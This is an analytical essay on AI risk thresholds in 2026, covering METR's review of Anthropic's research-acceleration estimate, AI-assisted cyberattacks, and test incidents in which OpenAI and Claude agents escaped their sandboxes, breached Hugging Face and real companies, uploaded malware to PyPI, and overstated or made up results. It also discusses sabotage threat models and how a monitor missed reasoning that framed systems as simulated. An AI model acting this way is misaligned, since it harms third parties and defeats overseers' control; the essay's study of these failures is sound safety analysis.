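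*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If so, the acceleration could compound, as faster research produces better research assistants. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check what METR considered.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up their AI research. This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up that research would worsen the danger that the threshold is about. But the redactions also leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

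METR's earlier reviews give some reason to trust that judgement. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't support the report's conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer to one question as negative.

The August report had a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that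 catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

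A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his comments, from an interview published on November 29.

Both statements can be true, because AI may only be making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Anthropic said something similar about itself in September, calling AI a key factor in maintaining its pace. But when Google DeepMind explained Argon's unusually high score in October, it did not name AI research assistance as the main cause, so either the company's view changed or Kavukcuoglu was speaking less precisely. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and neither shows how fast the company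 would have progressed without AI.

### The dispute over the Mythos 5.2 verdict

Four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic's system card placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the card's verdict on biology and tentatively accepted the one on misalignment, which Anthropic assesses separately. He objected to the verdict on automated research, writing "We Are Being Gaslit", because METR had just estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. He thinks such verdicts in general are "a function of vibes", though he says most turn out well.

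METR's findings don't support his objection on substitution, so it has to rest on acceleration. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, and nothing in its later assessment suggests that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

Whether research has sped up enough to meet Anthropic's test depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. Anthropic's September system card looked for a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If that means AI must account for the whole doubling, a pace 1.9 times the old one would fall short. With AI responsible for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. At the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to have doubled it. That figure is well inside METR's interval, but it isn't METR's central estimate.

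The policy's wording is looser. It requires a dramatic acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation, and an acceleration that is 80% due to AI fits that description. On this reading, 1.9 is too close to two for the measurement to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and if that period included a slow stretch, the ratio to Anthropic's fastest earlier pace would be lower.

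The acceleration condition is about the pace of progress, so it makes little sense to assess it one model at a time. A model could be an ordinary step up from its predecessor even if the company's research has doubled in speed. This weakens Anthropic's strongest defence, which is that the verdict was about one model, while METR measured a company that was also using unreleased ones.

Mowshowitz is therefore right that METR's findings made a plain "not crossed" hard to defend, at least on acceleration. "Gaslit" goes too far, since Anthropic had called its assessment uncertain and had let METR collect the evidence against it. The company had also said in a securities filing, the week before the card came out, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

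The policy also counts expectations, so the exact figure matters less. If the pace is already near double and METR sees nothing that would stop it from rising, Anthropic has good reason to expect a doubling even if one hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's November 10 declaration relied on expectations of this kind. In making it, the company adopted the position its critics had argued for, without conceding that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

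## Harm to real systems from misuse and unauthorised actions

A threshold verdict covers what a model can do, not whether anyone uses that ability to cause harm, whether the model does harmful things that nobody asked for, or how much damage results. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three questions, nearly all of it from cybersecurity. Criminals and spies had used AI models to steal data on a large scale, and models under test had broken into outside companies by themselves. None of these cases came close to the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

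### Attacks that people ran with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, with AI automating up to 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. But in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It also found that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes made up data.

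Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* discusses their scepticism and the commercial side of the story, but still treats jailbreaking as a legitimate concern. The 80% to 90% figure describes how much of the work the attackers gave to the model. It doesn't measure uplift, because a skilled group could hand 90% of an attack to a model and achieve no more than its own staff would have.

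Later cases are better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For several groups, Anthropic published technical traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. Microsoft had separately described one group's method of stealing data through hotel wifi.

| Attackers | What they used Claude for | What they took |
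|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably linked to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard | Phishing, parts of the break-ins, and rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Exploring victims' networks, writing scripts and exporting data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
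| Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock and building exploits | Student data from an education company, and citizens' addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Developing an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and managing AI subagents | About 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

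In most of these operations, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data while AI agents did much of the work in between. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This argument is most convincing for the hacktivist, who worked alone, and least convincing for the Russian group, which could presumably have hired them. There is no control group, so nobody can say how much these attackers would have stolen without AI. Anthropic also picked the most notable cases it found, and it can't count the ones it missed.

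Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys, so the attackers relied less on finding unknown flaws, the ability at the centre of OpenAI's Critical threshold, than on getting through victims' systems quickly. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and didn't need Anthropic's best models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those two and credits their safeguards, but attackers may also have found the other models good enough.

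At least one criminal has sought a better model than those already released. After stealing AI access keys from one vendor, a Russian-speaking attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

Some of the misuse fell outside the thresholds. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed.

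### No known biological attack

No publicly known biological attack has involved a frontier AI model. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted, so the concern isn't purely hypothetical, but a user can violate a company's rules without being close to carrying out an attack.

The lack of attacks is only weak evidence that the models are safe, because biological attacks are rare anyway. Suppose there would be one every ten years on average without AI, and that AI has doubled the rate since Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The chance of no attack in the following year and a half would still be about 74% (e^−0.3), compared with 86% (e^−0.15) if AI had made no difference.

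### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, the test of exploiting known flaws. It had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems between July 11 and 13.

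According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

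In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its later investigation found that training had probably encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

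Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and when it had no legitimate way to finish a task, it kept looking for other ways. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the software service. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved ((0.93/0.22) ÷ (0.07/0.78)).

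OpenAI also missed several chances to stop it. In May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff followed up on a security alert and found agents moving through the network, but let the test continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software service, so it shut the service down and fixed the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

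OpenAI interprets the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. In follow-up experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran in the set-up OpenAI uses in its products. The company says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

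That is reassuring for customers, although showing that safeguards would have stopped a known attack is easier than showing they will stop a new one. It is less reassuring for OpenAI's own research, because the company has to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do. The most capable models therefore often have the fewest restrictions before release, when people know least about how they behave.

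### The two-week training pause

OpenAI's pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, which is how the research model learned to take shortcuts. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25. This was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

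OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Stricter isolation and wider monitoring limit the damage a model can do, but they don't stop it from learning to cheat. The longer hold on OpenAI's largest run was more relevant to that problem, because the company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead.

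Anthropic didn't follow. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. By then, Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, it found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed.

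All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9.

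| Model | What it did | How Anthropic reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The most worrying case: it disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third parties' accounts | Misread the evidence, but stopped once it recognised that the systems were real |
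| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary look |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it changed its mind, and it now thinks the models pursued their task recklessly and showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

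The best evidence for the new reading comes from reruns of the Mythos 5 incident. If the model had made an honest mistake, stronger hints that the systems were real should have made it stop. When Anthropic added such hints, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued its attack about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have behaved well only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

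Anthropic still considers the misalignment narrow. The models did not pursue anything beyond the exercise, work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

The first three incidents involved six test runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably never put the model in a comparable position, so this rate probably understates how often models act this way when they are in one. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Models may behave differently in a real system, but the simulation is much better evidence of their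 behaviour in this situation than the overall rate is.

### How much the test conditions explain

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. A model it was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to a report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

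Configuration mistakes explain how Meta's model and the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents reached systems they should never have had access to. They don't explain what happened at OpenAI, where the agents broke through the barrier themselves, or a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

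The developers had told these models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. A model that goes too far in a hacking exercise won't necessarily do so when asked to organise email. Still, a professional security tester who found a real company's customer records would be expected to stop and ask, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack.

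The damage was limited partly because the models had modest goals. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, and Claude was looking for a piece of text. Containment had already failed, so the small losses are a poor guide to what a model with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done.

### Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings concerns sabotage, a different danger from a hacking test that goes beyond its intended limits. A model with broad access inside a company might, for example, alter the results of safety research, poison the training data of future models, or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control.

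Anthropic says this threat model already applies to its models because of how it uses them. Axios reported that in August the company was "heavily" using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, long independent tasks and generating data. A model used this way could plausibly carry out serious sabotage if it were misaligned in certain ways. Crossing this threshold therefore requires the access and ability to carry out such sabotage, but not evidence that the model would try.

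Anthropic had rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in February as very low but not negligible. In August it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the company's argument, shows how it breaks the risk down for each kind of misalignment:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

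For misalignment Anthropic has already observed, the first term is high. Anthropic argues that the other two are low, because the models have mostly been trying too hard to finish their tasks and because it would probably catch serious sabotage. For misalignment it hasn't observed, Anthropic relies mainly on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that claim is wrong, a lack of observed sabotage is much less reassuring.

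Anthropic's individual claims would still have supported a rating of "very low". The company chose "low" because it had become less certain of those claims, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Hugging Face breach, for instance, made it less confident that severe misalignment would emerge only if someone deliberately trained it into a model.

Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justifies the higher rating, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He also objects that the threat model focuses on intentional sabotage, when much of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of agents trying to raise their test scores. Agents that take over research systems to cheat on a test can corrupt safety research unintentionally.

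Anthropic argues in part that a model attempting sabotage would probably try many times, so monitoring would catch it at least once. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but only if its chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. In September, Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to review models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor with that weakness could miss all ten attempts. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably, so the company has other protection. However, it made its August estimate before it had found this weakness or concluded that the incidents involved misalignment.

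## Whether current models are dangerous themselves or stand-ins for later ones

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still took it very seriously as evidence about later systems, because equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. By the end of November, Anthropic was also worried about misuse of new models it had already built, and was holding them back until it had better filters.

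### Proxy models and direct objects of concern

A proxy model is a current model that researchers study because its properties may carry over to later, more dangerous systems. A model is a direct object of concern if it could already lead to severe harm through misuse, theft or its own actions.

A current model can stand in for later ones only in particular respects. Researchers might learn a lot from GPT-5.6 Sol about how later models will react to impossible tasks, but nothing about whether those models will be able to design a virus.

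In the other definition, "as it is now" covers a model's abilities and also its circumstances, which include its safeguards, who has access to it and how well the developer protects its weights. "Could" has to mean a probability too high to ignore given the size of the harm, because almost any tool could contribute to a catastrophe in some far-fetched way.

A model can fit both definitions, one of them or neither.

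| | Direct object of concern | Not a direct object of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Useful proxy | A leading model that can break into well-protected software and whose successors will come out of similar training | A weak older model that cheats on tests for reasons that may also apply to stronger ones |
| Not a useful proxy | A specialised program for designing viruses, built by a method that developers have since abandoned | A spam filter |

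Whether today's models are dangerous themselves and whether they are good stand-ins for later ones are separate questions that need different evidence. To establish that a model is itself dangerous, researchers have to show that it could lead to severe harm in its present circumstances. Showing that it is a good stand-in requires studying more than one model, because the evidence must show that some property persists from one generation to the next.

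### Where the proxy view comes from

The idea that present models matter as preparation for later ones is older than the thresholds. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) came out in March of that year, six months before the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy. It gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models:

- Some of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level.
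- Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Debate, in which models argue opposing sides in front of a judge.
- Researchers have to find out how safety methods and model behaviour change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

At that time, nearly all the danger was in the future. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and prioritized safety research over releasing it. Anthropic thought that some faults in existing models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), might be representative of the problems of human-level systems, but it warned against assuming that the same solutions would work for those systems.

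In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much. His account suggests that they were rather weak stand-ins for later models. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight".

Yet in 2023 his company considered that year's largest models essential for safety research. Both positions can be right if the early work was mostly meant to develop methods, not to observe dangerous behaviour. Still, in 2029 somebody may compare today's models to bacteria, so a researcher's enthusiasm for a model is weak evidence that it is a good proxy.

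### The argument that some current models are dangerous

The case for a present danger has four premises:

1. A dangerous-capability threshold marks an ability that could materially raise the risk of severe harm if nothing guarded it.
2. At least one current model has such an ability.
3. The safeguards around that model do not make the remaining risk negligible.
4. A model of which all this is true is a direct object of concern.

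Premise 1 is true by definition, but developers might have set their thresholds in the wrong places. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have given the best reasons to suspect this. Their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model's safety depends mostly on the setting where people use it. The relevant risk is marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A threshold defined by ability alone does not measure this. For example, if attackers can already download a model nearly as good as Astra, Astra without safeguards adds little risk.

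But marginal risk is a poor guide when several models can do the same harm. If attackers could carry out the same attack with any of three models, removing one would not stop them, so each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though removing all three would prevent the attack. It would be odd to conclude that none of the three is dangerous. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by using a 2021 baseline, which shows how much AI as a whole has added to the risk.

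Premise 2, that some model has such an ability, is hard to establish in biology, where the only large laboratory trial found no significant help for novices, and in automated research, where Anthropic based its declaration on expectations. Cybersecurity is the remaining candidate, but OpenAI has described only two complete attacks on hardened products, which may not count as "many".

However, the argument requires only that one model has crossed one threshold. Someone who thinks Astra falls short of Critical can still accept that it is past High. After its attacks on the browser and on AISI's simulated network, it is hard to see what more a model would have to do to reach High.

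The dispute is sharpest over premise 3, about safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By the time Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

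Safeguards that stop most of the problems can still leave more than a negligible risk. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. These safeguards also protect only the copies that the developer runs.

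The size of the possible harm matters too. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that does $200 billion in damage, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Few people would call that risk negligible, even though most would call the probability small. Nobody has measured the real probability, so this premise depends on judgement more than the others do.

Calling a model a direct object of concern means only that severe harm could come from this model and not just from a later one. It doesn't blame the model or settle where defences should go. A critic could accept the argument so far and still reject premise 4 by arguing that people do the harm and the model is only their tool, so defences belong where the harm happens, in email scanners or in the screening of DNA orders. This is often sensible advice about defences, but someone who wants better DNA screening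 because of what current models can do has already accepted that severe harm could come from them. The tool comparison also fails for the agents at Hugging Face, because nobody told them to attack it.

The argument is therefore fairly good for Astra and cyberattacks. It is weaker in biology, where the ability itself remains unproven.

### Misuse and loss of control

So far the argument has mostly been about misuse, but loss of control has different causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI planned its safeguards for Astra around a similar division.

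A model can already be dangerous through misuse while being only a stand-in for later models that could cause severe harm through loss of control. Misuse requires a capable model and a person willing to use it for harm, and such people already exist. Severe harm through loss of control requires a model that has the necessary abilities and access and pursues something harmful persistently enough to cause that harm. Current models have met some of these conditions. The agents in the 2026 incidents acted recklessly, but their goals were modest and they were bad at hiding what they had done.

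Models may soon go from being stand-ins for dangerous later models to being dangerous themselves. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is about the level OpenAI's framework counts as severe. If he is right, models could themselves become a loss-of-control concern between March and September 2027.

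The next table applies the distinction to four test cases, with the guarded and stolen versions of the same model on separate rows.

| Case | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A well-guarded model past a threshold | Direct danger, but much reduced | Mainly a proxy |
| The same model after someone steals the weights | Serious direct danger | Harder to contain, since the developer can no longer monitor it |
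| A model that can find zero-days and always obeys its limits | Direct danger if attackers can mislead it or steal it | No direct danger, and few failures to study |
| A weak older model that deceives its testers | Little direct danger | Proxy |
| A model that crosses a threshold only inside an elaborate tool setup | Direct danger from anyone who can build the setup | Proxy for later models that won't need the setup |

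#### A guarded model and a stolen copy

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come close to a controlled comparison because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable, Anthropic used a classifier to send requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards. Any judgment about whether the model's abilities cross a threshold applies equally to both, but a malicious user could do far more with Mythos.

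Stolen weights would be worse than either, since the thief could run the model without any classifier or monitoring. The guarded model already carries some of this risk. Let t be the chance that someone steals the weights, g the expected harm from the guarded model and u the expected harm from the stolen one. The total is then

expected harm = (1 − t) × g + t × u.

As a made-up example, if the chance of theft (t) is 2%, the harm from the guarded model (g) is 1 and the harm from a stolen model (u) is 100, the total expected harm is 2.98, and theft accounts for about two thirds of it. Halving the harm from the guarded model would lower the total to 2.49, while halving the chance of theft would lower it to 1.99. When safeguards work well, a developer may therefore reduce harm more by securing the weights than by improving its classifiers further.

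#### A capable model that obeys its limits

A perfectly obedient model would pose little risk of loss of control, but its safety against misuse would depend on whose limits it obeys and how much it knows about the situation. *AI safety is not a model property* illustrates this with phishing emails, which look like ordinary emails. The malicious part is usually on the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. Similarly, an attacker could claim to maintain a program and ask the model to check it for flaws. The model would then give the attacker a zero-day while staying within its limits as it understood them.

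Astra is the nearest real example. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Both ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The result is reassuring about loss of control, but Astra's hacking ability is still just as useful to an attacker who gets past its safeguards.

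A clean test record also doesn't prove that a model never misbehaves. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

#### A weak model that deceives its testers

A weak model that lies to its testers can do little harm by itself, so it matters mainly as a proxy for later models. How good a proxy it is depends on why it lies. If its training rewarded it for appearing to succeed, and developers still train models that way, the problem could easily recur in a stronger model that is better at hiding it. If it lied because it misunderstood the test, a stronger model might stop lying.

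Sol and Astra show the uncertainty in inferring a later model's behavior from an earlier one's. Projecting Sol's 56% onto its successor, Astra, would have been badly wrong, partly because OpenAI had changed the training. A fault in an old model is much better evidence of what can go wrong if nobody fixes it than of what the next model will do.

If a model deceives its testers, they can't trust a test that makes it look weak on its own. They also need evidence the model can't easily manipulate, such as how much computing power went into training it, or how it performs after further training meant to bring out a hidden ability.

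#### A model that needs an elaborate setup

Some models cross a threshold only with a lot of help from other software. OpenAI's summary of its verdict covers what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and the browser attack used up to 64 subagents. The model and its tools crossed the threshold together, but developers are right to count this as a crossing if attackers could build a similar setup. If only the developer could build it, the direct danger is mostly inside the developer's own systems, where the Hugging Face attack began.

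Testing models with elaborate tooling also gives early warning about later models. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only screen images. If hacking ability develops in a similar way, what a model can do today with expert tooling roughly forecasts what a later one will do with hardly any.

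### The view that the danger is overstated

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of a calmer view. They set it out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents its scenario as the median outcome. They want societies to rely on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and think drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make things much worse.

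The argument that AI will spread slowly is about jobs, though people often treat it as a general reason not to panic. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Its argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a normal part of defence.

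That precedent is encouraging, but the earlier transition was rough. The same essay describes a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops, and predicts that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time. The older tools also mostly found flaws that people then had to exploit, whereas Astra both finds and exploits them.

The 2026 incidents changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in cybersecurity. They now think there is enough evidence that the balance will shift towards attackers to justify urgent action. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks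 and biological weapons, and defend against each. They also say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

This view of misuse in cybersecurity is much closer to the four-premise argument than the label "normal technology" suggests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about remedies. If open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, restricting a model gives defenders a few months, and Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should put far more effort into what happens after that.

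Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, is more dismissive. He thinks AI executives are repeating a thirty-year-old story about cyber-catastrophe, in which disaster is always inevitable and the press treats the scenario itself as evidence. His warning about scenarios is fair, since a company that rehearses for a blackout has not shown that one is coming. But the evidence about Astra comes from working exploits and simulated break-ins. Earlier forecasters of cyber doom could not offer evidence in this form.

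*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that this isn't the most important question. It names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity is now the better example if we judge by what models have been shown to do, though biology probably has the higher potential death toll.

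### The view that current models are poor guides

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the view that current models can stand in for later ones. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) distinguishes the time before an AI is able to overpower humanity from the time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on a system that, unlike those tested, could overpower humanity, and that there would be no second try if the methods failed.

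The main objection to the proxy view is that a method can work on weaker models precisely because they are weaker. Anthropic raised this objection itself in 2023, in one of the founding statements of the view. It used a chess analogy, in which a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. It also conceded that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

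On this view, good behaviour in current models is not very reassuring, even though bad behaviour is worrying. Astra's refusal to attack off-limits systems could mean that OpenAI has learned how to train models to respect limits, but the test results are also consistent with Astra having learned to respect limits only when it has little to gain from breaking them.

Kapoor and Narayanan take nearly the opposite position. They think the 2026 incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because rogue behaviour became obvious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, small failures will keep happening before large ones, and current models are good proxies for later ones.

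The incidents are only weak evidence that danger grows gradually, because people mostly notice the agents that hide badly. As a hypothetical example, clumsy incidents might have had a 90% chance of happening by now if danger grows gradually, and a 70% chance if models first fail clumsily and later become able to hide. Someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should then raise the probability of gradual danger only from 50% to about 56%. A much better test would be whether developers can find misbehaviour that a model is competently trying to hide.

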